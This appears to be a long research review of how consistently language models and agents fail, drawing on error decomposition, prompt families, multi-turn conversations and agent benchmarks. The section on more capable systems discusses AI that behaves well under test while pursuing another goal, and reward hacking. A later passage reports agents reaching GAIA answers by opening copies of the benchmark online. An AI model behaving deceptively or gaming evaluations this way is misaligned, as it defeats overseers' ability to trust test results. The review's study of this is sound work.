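Averaging is one such correction. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32, and compared the groups. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the squared bias stayed the same.

For the scattered model, a group of 32 would reduce the variance from 0.72 to about 0.02 and the total error from 1.2 to 0.50. The repeating model's error would fall only to 0.74, because more of it is bias. Error-incoherence would drop below 0.05 for both, since almost all the variance would be gone. A low score can therefore mean that the errors averaging can remove are already gone. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is often impractical for agents, whose actions may be impossible to undo.

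Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when models judge their own work. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, each produced 128 solutions to every mathematics, programming and puzzle problem. Each model then scored its own solutions, and the software selected the highest-scoring one.

For each pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, let p be the chance that the incorrect one scores at least as high. Then

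p = p² + p(1 − p)

where p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance. If p is 0.3, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21. Buvanesh and colleagues repeated each scoring procedure 20 times to estimate the two parts. As they spent more on scoring, the order of the solutions became more stable, but some incorrect solutions kept coming out ahead of correct ones.

The bias fell at first and then levelled off. If a pair usually comes out in the wrong order, averaging more scores makes that happen even more often, as with majority voting. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate from the trend in variance and estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error.

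The paper's best method scored solutions in random groups of four, which improved selection by up to seven percentage points. Its accuracy still levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128, the score a perfect judge would reach.

### Larger models

Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did, and the effect of size was much less clear. Hägele and colleagues divided the MMLU questions into five groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had less bias and less variance in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions, because variance fell faster than bias, but rose on the hardest questions, because bias fell faster. It also rose with size on the hardest questions for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

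The paper's abstract emphasised that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". LessWrong user RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that models became more coherent with size or stayed the same in most of the experiments. Gemma 3's error-incoherence on MMLU fell in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the hardest, and the increases for Qwen3 looked like noise.

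RobertM first claimed that coherence improved in almost every experiment, but corrected this after another user, David Johnston, pointed out counterexamples. One of the paper's authors replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets, but that greater capability does not consistently make errors more coherent. The revised blog post calls the relationship "inconsistent". Both sides have evidence for that description, and neither has shown a general trend.

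Error-incoherence could rise with model size even if larger models were more consistent. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 questions out of 100. On another 20, it gives the correct answer half the time and one particular wrong answer the other half. Its error-incoherence is 0.10. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to five of the questions and splits its answers in the same way on ten. It makes a fifth as many errors and is inconsistent on half as many questions, but its error-incoherence is 0.25.

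Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the reported rise. They calculated four other measures for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions:

- the entropy of the answers to each question
- how often two samples disagree
- how often a sample differs from the model's most common answer
- how often the model misses a question that it usually gets right

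All four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, and they did so on GPQA too. Larger models therefore gave steadier answers, even where variance made up a larger share of their error. These measures are more useful than error-incoherence for judging whether a second run will give a different answer. Error-incoherence is still relevant when deciding whether to average several runs, because it shows how much of the remaining error averaging could remove.

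Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. They think this suggests that models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it reliably.

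RobertM answers that the smallest networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they tended to aim elsewhere. Variance also has a different meaning in this experiment, where Hägele and colleagues measured it across 4,096 starting points. It is not evidence that the networks would behave differently if rerun from the same point. They always chose the highest-scoring token, so they should follow the same path each time.

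### What follows for more capable systems

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like "industrial accidents", the "hot mess" of the title. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and there is a meltdown. This differs from a common fear in AI safety, that a very capable system will consistently pursue a goal nobody intended. Such a system's failures would be mostly bias.

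RobertM's main complaint is that "incoherence" means something else in ordinary English. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its squared bias is one millionth, its error-incoherence is 0.999, even though it hardly ever makes an error. A broken model that always produces the same wrong output scores 0, which counts as perfectly coherent. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model is confused or incapable of carrying out a plan.

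The authors largely accepted this point. One of them replied that the word had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". This author distinguished that property from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single transcript are related. Hägele and colleagues changed "incoherence" in the conference abstract to "error-incoherence" in the later version of the paper.

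They also revised the blog post, changing "Variance dominates on complex tasks" to "Errors are variance dominated on long tasks" and noting that this was the most robust finding. In place of a heading that said the results shifted the priorities of alignment research, they recommended worrying "relatively more" about *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well in training. They kept the nuclear power plant example and added that the method needs clear targets, such as correct answers or automatic tests, so it can reveal little about open-ended or hidden goals.

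The two sides still disagree about extrapolation. RobertM thinks that the experiments don't justify any conclusion about systems far more capable than the ones tested. An author replied that measured trends in AI have often continued from toy systems to powerful models, and are a better guide than thought experiments. That argument is reasonable for the link with reasoning length, which appeared in every task, but weak for model size, because the direction of that trend depends on the experiment.

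RobertM also objects that the paper ignores deceptive systems, which would behave well under test and pursue another goal later. The author answered that such a system would show up as bias, because it would keep steering towards the same unwanted outcome. That would be true once it started doing so, but while it was behaving well it would make no errors for the method to divide into bias and variance.

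Johnston gives the best argument for taking the results seriously. A system that is very good at pursuing goals but has the wrong goal should usually fail consistently, so failures that are mostly variance are some evidence against that kind of system. However, Johnston calls this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

Hägele and colleagues believe that in their tasks the goal the models were trained on matched the intended one, so most of their experiments left out a central case of concern, in which the two goals differ. In that case, they expect that bias could come to dominate as models improve, because better training would only make a model pursue the wrong goal more accurately.

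### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of experiments on models from 2026. The closest work measures other kinds of consistency. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models' probability judgments fit together. For example, the chance that a train is late should equal the average of its chances of being late with and without snow, weighted by how likely snow is. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, at about 400 and 500 tokens per answer, and wording that drew out longer reasoning did not change the judgments' coherence. These results don't contradict Hägele and colleagues, because a model could give the same incoherent probabilities on every run.

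Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, for contradictions between runs. They asked each model each of 175 questions 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then grouped the answers to each question, separating those that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. On average, a model's answers to a question were equivalent to 1.06 equally common positions, where 1 would mean that all 20 answers were compatible. All 20 were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

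The questions were short and either had high stakes or an obvious best answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Graham and colleagues chose them because even a perfectly consistent model can give varying answers if a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o had to choose between two options. When the researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Some of the variance in answers to Hägele and colleagues' safety questions may have a similar explanation, since a model with no settled view about being disconnected still had to pick an option.

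These results are reassuring about simple questions, but they don't test the finding about long reasoning, because Graham and colleagues turned reasoning off or kept it low in every model that had it.

They found far more contradictions in versions of GPT-4.1 that had received extra training on narrow and often harmful material, which researchers use as stand-ins for misaligned AI. The version trained to write insecure code had the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question, and gave five incompatible accounts of itself in 20 answers to "Who are you?". Its harmful behaviour did not come from one stable character. However, the extra training also lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 94% to 78%, so its contradictions may partly reflect general incompetence. Two other versions, trained on politically slanted answers to economics questions, kept their mathematical ability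 but still contradicted themselves more than the original model. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary material into their training data made them as consistent as the original.

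## Changes of wording and context

Rerunning a prompt shows whether a failure recurs, but not whether the cause is the task or something particular to that prompt. Suppose a model misreads the date on an invoice in every run. The cause may be the supplier's date format, in which case the model will misread the supplier's other invoices too, or it may be a coffee stain on that page. Testing the model on a few more invoices in the same format can show which it is.

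A *prompt family* is a group of prompts that pose the same kind of task with small changes. If a model fails the whole family, it probably can't do the task. If it fails only one prompt, something about that prompt caused the failure.

### How one test builds its families

*Humanity's First Exam* consists of 136 families of four prompts. Kelly (2026) announced it for Google on 24 November 2026 in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

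Each family started from one prompt, the *seed*, which tested a single skill such as counting objects or putting a list in order. Kelly and colleagues then wrote variants of the seed by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of a picture. They tried to keep the skill and the difficulty the same, but the answer could change. Of the 315 complete families they began with, they dropped 64 because too few people could solve the seed, and another 115 after an audit found problems such as ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers.

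The variants differ in more than wording. In one family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of each word in a picture. One variant asks about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, another about every vowel in a phrase, and another about the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. Each of the four prompts has its own picture and answer. If a model fails only on the neon sign, the reason could be the new rule, the new picture or the colours. The test therefore shows whether a skill carries over to a closely related prompt, but can't isolate the effect of wording.

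### Scoring a whole family

The main score is *family pass^4*, the chance that a model gets all four prompts right on four runs each, or 16 runs in all. Kelly and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the pass^4 scores of the four prompts. A model that gets every prompt right on five runs out of six has a pass^4 of 1/3 on each, so its family score is (1/3)^4, or about 1%. A model that always fails one prompt and always passes the other three scores zero.

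*Family pass@4* is the chance that at least one of the 16 runs succeeds. The *Family Reliability Gap* is family pass@4 minus family pass^4. These are the results for seven of the 18 models, all at their highest reasoning setting:

| Model | Single runs (pass@1) | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 7.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 13.1 |
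| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 19.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 36.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 80.1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the best family score and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has the worst. Small differences on single runs grow when all 16 runs have to succeed. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single runs and 29.4 points behind on the family score.

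The family score also depends on whether failures repeat. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of failing on each run, it would pass all 16 runs only 70% of the time (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It scores 92.4% because nearly all its failures recur on the same few prompts, so only a few families fail. GPT-6.2 Sol solved at least as many prompts when it had four attempts, but it failed intermittently on more of them and scored 5.5 points lower.

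Averaged over the 18 models, failures split roughly evenly between steady and intermittent. But intermittent failures make up a much larger share for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, as the gap between its pass@4 and pass^4 shows.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability is rarely the reason leading models fail these tasks, citing family pass@4 scores at or near 100% for the top models. But that measure is very lenient, since a model passes even if it always solves one of the four prompts and never solves the other three. The scores for single prompts are better evidence. The top five models solve 97% to 98% of prompts at least once in four runs, so they usually have the ability, but they fail the remaining 2% to 3% in all four runs.

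The failures that longer reasoning removes are mostly intermittent. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high, its pass@4 rose by only 1.4 points, while its pass^4 rose by 9.4 and its family score by 17.4. Nearly all of the improvement was on text and symbols. The family score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks. Some models gained nothing, such as Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 86.8% on the low setting and 85.8% on the highest.

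### Whether one failure predicts another

If failures came from the task, a model that failed one prompt would usually fail the others in its family too. Gemini 4 Carbon's failures were much closer to random. Its pass^4 is 93.8% for the average prompt. Its family score would be 77.4% (0.938^4) if its failures were scattered across the families at random, and 93.8% if it always passed or failed a whole family. The actual score was 80.5%. Among the top 12 models, the family score was between 1.9 and 7.8 points above what random scattering would give.

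Kelly and colleagues conclude that one failure only weakly predicts another within a family of prompts. They estimate the correlation at 0.09 to 0.20, where 0 means that a failure on one prompt doesn't help predict failures on the others in its family and 1 means that the prompts always fail together.

Weak correlations can matter when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails 5% of prompts and the correlation is 0.15. After it fails one prompt, the chance that it fails a given sibling is 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95, or about 19%. That is nearly four times the usual rate, so the siblings of a failed prompt are a good place to look for more failures. But the model will pass about 81% of them. If a company sent every task of that kind to a clerk after one failure, most of the clerk's work would be unnecessary.

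Each of the top 12 models also failed on only one prompt in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed at all, getting the other three right on all six runs. Rare failures would produce much the same pattern by chance, so this is not strong evidence that failures are specific to single prompts. If a model failed on a random 5% of prompts, 92% of its failing families would contain just one failed prompt. At 15%, the figure would be 77%. The reported shares are somewhat lower than chance would give, which fits the weak correlation.

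These scores measure only whether each answer is right or wrong. Kelly and colleagues labelled the causes of failures separately but do not report whether a model that fails two siblings makes the same kind of mistake on both.

### Different models fail on the same prompt

A model's failure on one prompt is a poor predictor of its results on the other prompts in the family, but a good predictor of how other models will do on the same prompt. In families where at least three of the 18 models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average. It would have accounted for 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt in the family. That is well above a quarter because some failures cluster by chance. If three models each fail one of four prompts at random, there is a 5 in 8 chance that at least two of them fail the same one.

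In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed it in 78 of 108 runs (72%), compared with 11 of 324 runs (3%) for the other three prompts combined. The 18 models come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and no two of these companies supplied more than 13 of them, so the 15 that failed must include models from all three. Kelly and colleagues had checked this family by hand and found the task and the answer clear.

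Models can therefore share a failure that is hard to predict from the task. Imagine 100 invoices in the same format, one of which has a stamp across the total. The format gives no reason to expect a model to fail on that invoice, but the stamp obscures the same digits for every model, so a second model may well misread the total too. Kelly and colleagues found something similar in pictures, where partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the failures they labelled.

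This makes a second model less useful as a check than its average accuracy suggests, though the family results do not show how often two models give the same wrong answer.

### Choosing prompts that models fail

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four runs, and a variant only if at least one of seven models did. This excluded prompts that every model passed, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for a random selection of easy tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score of 92.4% therefore does not mean that it would fail 7.6% of everyday tasks.

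The filter was not very strict. Together, the seven models had 28 runs on each variant. If every run had a 5% chance of failing, at least one would fail about 76% of the time (1 − 0.95^28). One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fails 35% of single runs on the finished test, so its failures alone may have let many prompts into the test.

Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had collected the prompts, so nobody chose the prompts to defeat those models. But most are successors to models used in that collection, and probably share some of their weaknesses.

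The filter also affects the comparison between seeds and variants. For each of the top 12 models, pass^4 scores on the two sets differed by at most 4.5 points, which Kelly and colleagues take as a sign that seeds and variants are similarly difficult. Some similarity was to be expected, since at least one model had to fail each seed and each variant for it to be included.

Discarding variants that every model passed could raise or lower the correlation within families. The remaining variants in a family are more alike, which would raise it. But the filter also favours variants that are hard for their own reasons, such as a confusing picture, which would lower it. Measuring the correlation in unfiltered families would show which effect is larger.

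### Changing only the wording

*Prompt sensitivity* is the extent to which results change with the wording of a request. To measure it, researchers have to change the wording while keeping the information and the correct answer the same. Laban and Hayashi (2025) did this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, as a control for a larger experiment. They rewrote each of 600 instructions as a list of short points. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems.

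Across 15 models, the average score on the lists was 95% of the score on the original instructions. The smallest models dropped to between 86% and 92%, so they were more sensitive to the wording.

An average can hide changes in both directions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well on the lists as on the originals overall (100.4%), but it lost 12 points on database queries and gained 8 on table captions. Within a task, some instructions could likewise go from pass to fail while others go from fail to pass. A company that tests two wordings should compare the results prompt by prompt.

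### Requests spread over several messages

In the larger experiment, models received the same points one message at a time. In one arithmetic problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two every 15 minutes because they melt, and wants 60. He needs five hours. A simulated user first asks how long the boy will need and supplies the other facts in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, and then has to abandon that answer.

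Laban and Hayashi simulated more than 200,000 conversations, with ten runs for each instruction. Average performance was 39% lower when an instruction was split across several messages than when the models got it all at once, even though the split conversations gave the model several attempts and ended as soon as it got the answer right. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to lower performance.

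They divided the loss into two parts. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, roughly how well it does on its best runs. *Unreliability* is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points.

These figures are easy to misread because four of the six tasks are scored pass or fail. With ten such runs, the usual way of calculating percentiles gives an aptitude of 100 if at least two runs pass, and an unreliability of 100 if at least two pass and at least two fail. A model that passes an instruction ten times out of ten in a single message but only twice out of ten in conversation therefore has the same aptitude in both, though its success rate falls from 100% to 20%. The small loss of aptitude means that the models could still solve most instructions some of the time in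 conversation, but they failed intermittently on many that they had done reliably in a single message.

Setting the temperature to zero helped much less in conversations than with single messages. For GPT-4o, it cut unreliability from about 18 points to 3 when the whole instruction came in one message. In conversation, unreliability was still about 30 points with both the model and the simulated user at zero. Laban and Hayashi suggest that a difference of one token in an early message can change everything that follows.

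Repeating the information helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% in conversation, 65% when each new message repeated everything the user had said so far, and 77% when a last message restated all the points. It scored 91% when given the same points at the start of a fresh conversation, so the earlier exchanges seem to have lowered its performance even after the points were restated. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to gather their requirements into one message and start a new conversation.

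They also looked for causes and found that the models often proposed a complete solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own earlier answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and their long replies introduced further assumptions. But the main scores track only success, so they don't show whether a model fails in the same way each time.

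The problem did not affect every task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a German document about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. New sentences did not require them to change their earlier translations. Models may do worse in real conversations than in the simulated ones, since real users change their minds and may never supply all the facts. But few people reveal their requirements as gradually as the simulated users did, which may make real conversations easier in that respect.

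### Newer tests of conversations

The 2025 experiment used models that are now old. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the tests on newer models, accuracy fell by 33%, compared with 39% in 2025. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

The loss was smaller when models answered factual questions with the help of a search system. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) turned 750 questions into conversations and tested ten models, running each conversation five times. Answer quality fell by an average of 11.7%, and by 16.3% when the system searched using only the latest message. Differences between runs grew by 47%. The smaller loss fits Laban and Hayashi's expectation that performance drops less when models find a fact than when they build up a solution and revise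 it.

Handa and Azad also separated two types of failure. In one, the search missed the right documents because of the new wording, so they never reached the model. In the other, the search found the evidence over the course of the conversation, but the model failed to combine it. The two failures need different remedies. Repeating the earlier messages almost closed the gap for some search methods but not for others. The 47% measures only answer quality, so it can't show whether a system alternates between the two failures or repeats the same one.

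In Handa and Azad's tests, the search method that did best on complete questions also gave the best answers in conversation when it searched using all the messages. Its average score there was about 44 out of 100, against 41 for the next best method, so the simpler test would have led to the right choice. However, it lost the most points in conversation, which Handa and Azad treat as a warning against testing only complete questions.

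Training can remove much of the problem, at least in small models. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to wait for the whole request before answering. As examples to follow, it used the models' own answers to instructions given in full. It concludes that the gap is "largely closeable", though it tested only about 100 instructions per task.

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) focuses more on the type of failure. Five models answered mathematics problems, including some with no solution, and the user then questioned their answers in three different ways. Each model was unreliable in a characteristic way. Some almost never accepted a valid correction, while others gave way even when the user's objection was misleading. Two such models could have the same failure rate and still need opposite treatment, because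 asking "are you sure?" cannot correct a model that never backs down, but it can lead a model that always backs down to abandon a correct answer.

### When a model judges its own work

The context also changes when a model checks something it wrote earlier. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured whether ten models agreed with themselves when they first produced something to meet a requirement and then judged whether it did. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then answer it.

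Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 on this test and GPT-5.2 only 0.13, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random variation explains little of such disagreement. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times each, on average 92% of the runs matched the most common result.

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether a model is more reliable when its answers agree with each other. They used a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, and recorded which of them each model reproduced. This method tracks known types of failure, so it would miss any mistakes that are not in the collection.

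Models with higher self-agreement scores made more of these mistakes, even after accounting for their scores on a medical exam. By the paper's estimate, a self-agreement score 0.1 higher went with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. The link is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but it is based on only ten models, which differ in many other ways.

This is probably partly because agreement includes cases where a model approves its own bad work. One test asked the model for a correct answer with incomplete reasoning, then checked whether it would accept that answer. The link was much weaker without this test. In the medical collection, models often gave sensible general advice but left out when the patient should seek urgent care, and a model that approved its own answer of this kind would count as consistent.

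Another possibility is that some models say yes to almost anything. Such models would score well on many of the agreement tests without applying any standard. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate this habit from real consistency.

The link also disappeared within individual models. If a model's answers agreed more on one medical topic than another, the model was not noticeably more likely to make mistakes on that topic (p = 0.66). A hospital could use the agreement score as one warning sign when choosing between models, but not to decide which of a model's answers a doctor should review.

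## Agents that work in many steps

Two runs of an agent can reach the same result through different steps, or take the same steps and make different mistakes. Suppose a company expands its model's job from copying invoices into the accounts to looking up each invoice's supplier, finding the order, entering the amount and scheduling the payment. On Monday's run, the model picks a supplier with a similar name and pays the wrong firm. On Tuesday's run of the same invoice, it finds the right supplier but enters $480 as $840. Both runs take the same four actions in the same order and at about the same cost, but the company would need different checks to catch the two errors.

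Runs can therefore differ in their results, the actions they take, the order of those actions, their cost and where they go wrong. Researchers have measured results, actions and costs far more often than where runs go wrong.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code, of which they used 165. The other benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test, from which they used only 26 of the 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent ran every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. Their twelve metrics fall into four groups:

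| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether runs of one task agree in result, kinds of action, order of actions, and use of time and money |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right, and a score that combines the two |
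| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

To test robustness, the researchers injected faults into about one tool call in five and had a model rewrite each request five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. To test predictability, they asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task.

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

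(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, a task can score as follows:

| Successes in five runs | p | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

A task loses almost two-thirds of its outcome consistency score if the agent fails one run in five, but loses nothing if the agent fails all five. This fits the researchers' preference for failures that a company can expect. The score therefore means little without the agent's accuracy. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team posts its results, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds only 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80.

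The tracker's current formula replaces one that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so that four successes in five counted as no better than three. While checking their software, the team also found and blocked ways for agents to reach the GAIA answers, such as opening copies of the benchmark online. Copying the answers would make an agent look very consistent.

The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 80.0% of the time and scores 0.85 for outcome consistency. If it had a 20% chance of failing each task, its consistency score would average only about 0.49 over five runs, so it must mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks each time. It would score 0.85 if, for example, about three-quarters of its tasks came out the same way in all five runs and the rest split four to one. Rabanser and colleagues still consider outcome consistency low, because agents that can do a task often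 don't succeed every time. They add that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled faulty tools and changed formats well, but their sensitivity to rephrasing varied widely. Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed, but on GAIA they are not noticeably better at predicting which tasks they will fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models have more ways to solve a task.

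In late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All the models added since January were noticeably more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The tracker had no results yet for the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Actions and their order

Rabanser and colleagues compare the *trajectories* of an agent's runs, the sequences of actions it took, in two ways. One, the distributional measure, ignores order and compares what share of each run's actions were searches, file reads and so on. The score is 1 if every run has the same shares and 0 if no two runs have any kind of action in common.

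The sequential measure depends on the order of the actions. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one run's sequence into another's, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose an agent looks up the customer, then the purchase, and then issues a refund. On the next run, it looks up the purchase before the customer. Each action makes up the same share of both runs, so the distributional score is 1. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two changes, so the sequential score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

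Across runs, all 15 agents on the tracker are more consistent in how often they take each kind of action (0.84 on average) than in the order of their actions (0.70). Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and see it as a weakness in planning.

Differences in run length could explain part of the gap. If an agent searches and reads once on one run, then does both twice in the same order on the next, the shares are again identical but the sequential score is 0.5. Run lengths do vary. Resource consistency, which covers costs, time and the number of actions, is between 0.68 and 0.81 on the tracker. These scores mean a typical variation of roughly 20% to 40% around the average.

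Princeton University's *Methodology* defines the trajectory measures to compare only successful runs, because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons. But the formulas in the final paper include all pairs of runs. Neither version compares failed runs separately, so a high trajectory score does not show that an agent fails in the same way each time.

### When consistent behaviour goes with success

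Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that require facts from more than one document. The models could search for documents, open them and give an answer. Each model answered every question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs, and Mehta counted the different action sequences in each set of ten. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time when a set had one or two different sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time when it had four or more.

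Difficulty explains part of this difference, because hard questions can cause both more searching and more mistakes. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link remained for three models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model was both consistent and correct on 68% of the questions, which left little variation to explain.

The 36 hardest questions gave 144 question-model pairs. In 61 of them, the model used only one or two action sequences, and the grading program marked 52 of those 61 wrong. About 30% of the 52 were grading mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 real errors, or roughly 60% of the 61 consistent pairs.

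The error rate on hard questions was bound to be high, because Mehta defined them as those the models got right less than 40% of the time. With more lenient grading, consistent behaviour was associated with better answers even on these questions. Still, the 36 errors show that an agent can repeat its steps and be wrong. Varied behaviour sometimes helped. In 27 of the 69 hard cases with four or more different action sequences, at least one run found the right answer.

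A more accurate model can also make errors that are harder to notice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right more often than Llama 3.1 70B (81.5% against 73.7%), but 61% of its errors were on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% of Llama's. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points for any model. Accepting an answer only if all three runs agreed raised accuracy more, to 87% or 88% for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

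*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) distinguished an agent's choice of tool from its *arguments*, the details it enters into the tool, such as a search term or a date. Six models carried out 19 office tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs. One task was to find an email, look up the sender and schedule a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. The average similarity between repeated runs was 0.87 for the sequences of tools and 0.69 for the arguments.

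The order of actions was probably more stable than in Rabanser and colleagues' tests because the tasks were short. Even the hard ones took only three tool calls on average, so it is unsurprising that 60% of the differences between runs first appeared in the first two steps.

Where tool sequences were most alike, 90.2% of runs succeeded, and where they were least alike, 61.2% did. Part of this link comes from the grading, because any run that left out a required tool was graded as a failure. If an agent leaves out such a tool on some runs, its sequences become less similar and its success rate falls.

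Differences in arguments had no significant link with success. That makes sense if the differences are trivial, as when "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact, but the invoice agent could also call the same tool with $480 in one run and $840 in another. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common safety violation in Rabanser and colleagues' τ-bench runs, and an agent can make these errors even if it calls the same tools in the same order every time.

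Vague requests reduced the similarity of arguments from 0.72 to 0.52, and Yagubyan concludes that clearer instructions would improve consistency more than changing the model. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also reports that clarifying the instructions made agents more reliable. The researchers suspect that runs still differ with clearer instructions because agents choose different plans, some more robust than others.

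### Consistency across different tasks

An agent that behaves consistently across runs of one task may approach another task quite differently. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) tested this with 9,191 recorded runs of six agents on software-repair tasks. They described each run by twelve features, including its number of steps and the share spent on searching, editing and testing. They trained a program to predict success from these features and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction for each run. Two runs count as similar if the same features pushed their predictions in the same direction. The similarity score is 1 when the patterns match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

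Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.83 for consistency across tasks and 0.81 across repeated attempts at the same task. Three agents based on Llama models scored below 0.1 across tasks but between 0.3 and 0.35 on repeated attempts, so they were somewhat repeatable on any one task but had no common approach across tasks. Agents with similar success rates can differ widely in consistency. GPT-4o solved 25% of its tasks and the largest Llama agent solved 26%, but they scored 0.81 and 0.07 for consistency across tasks.

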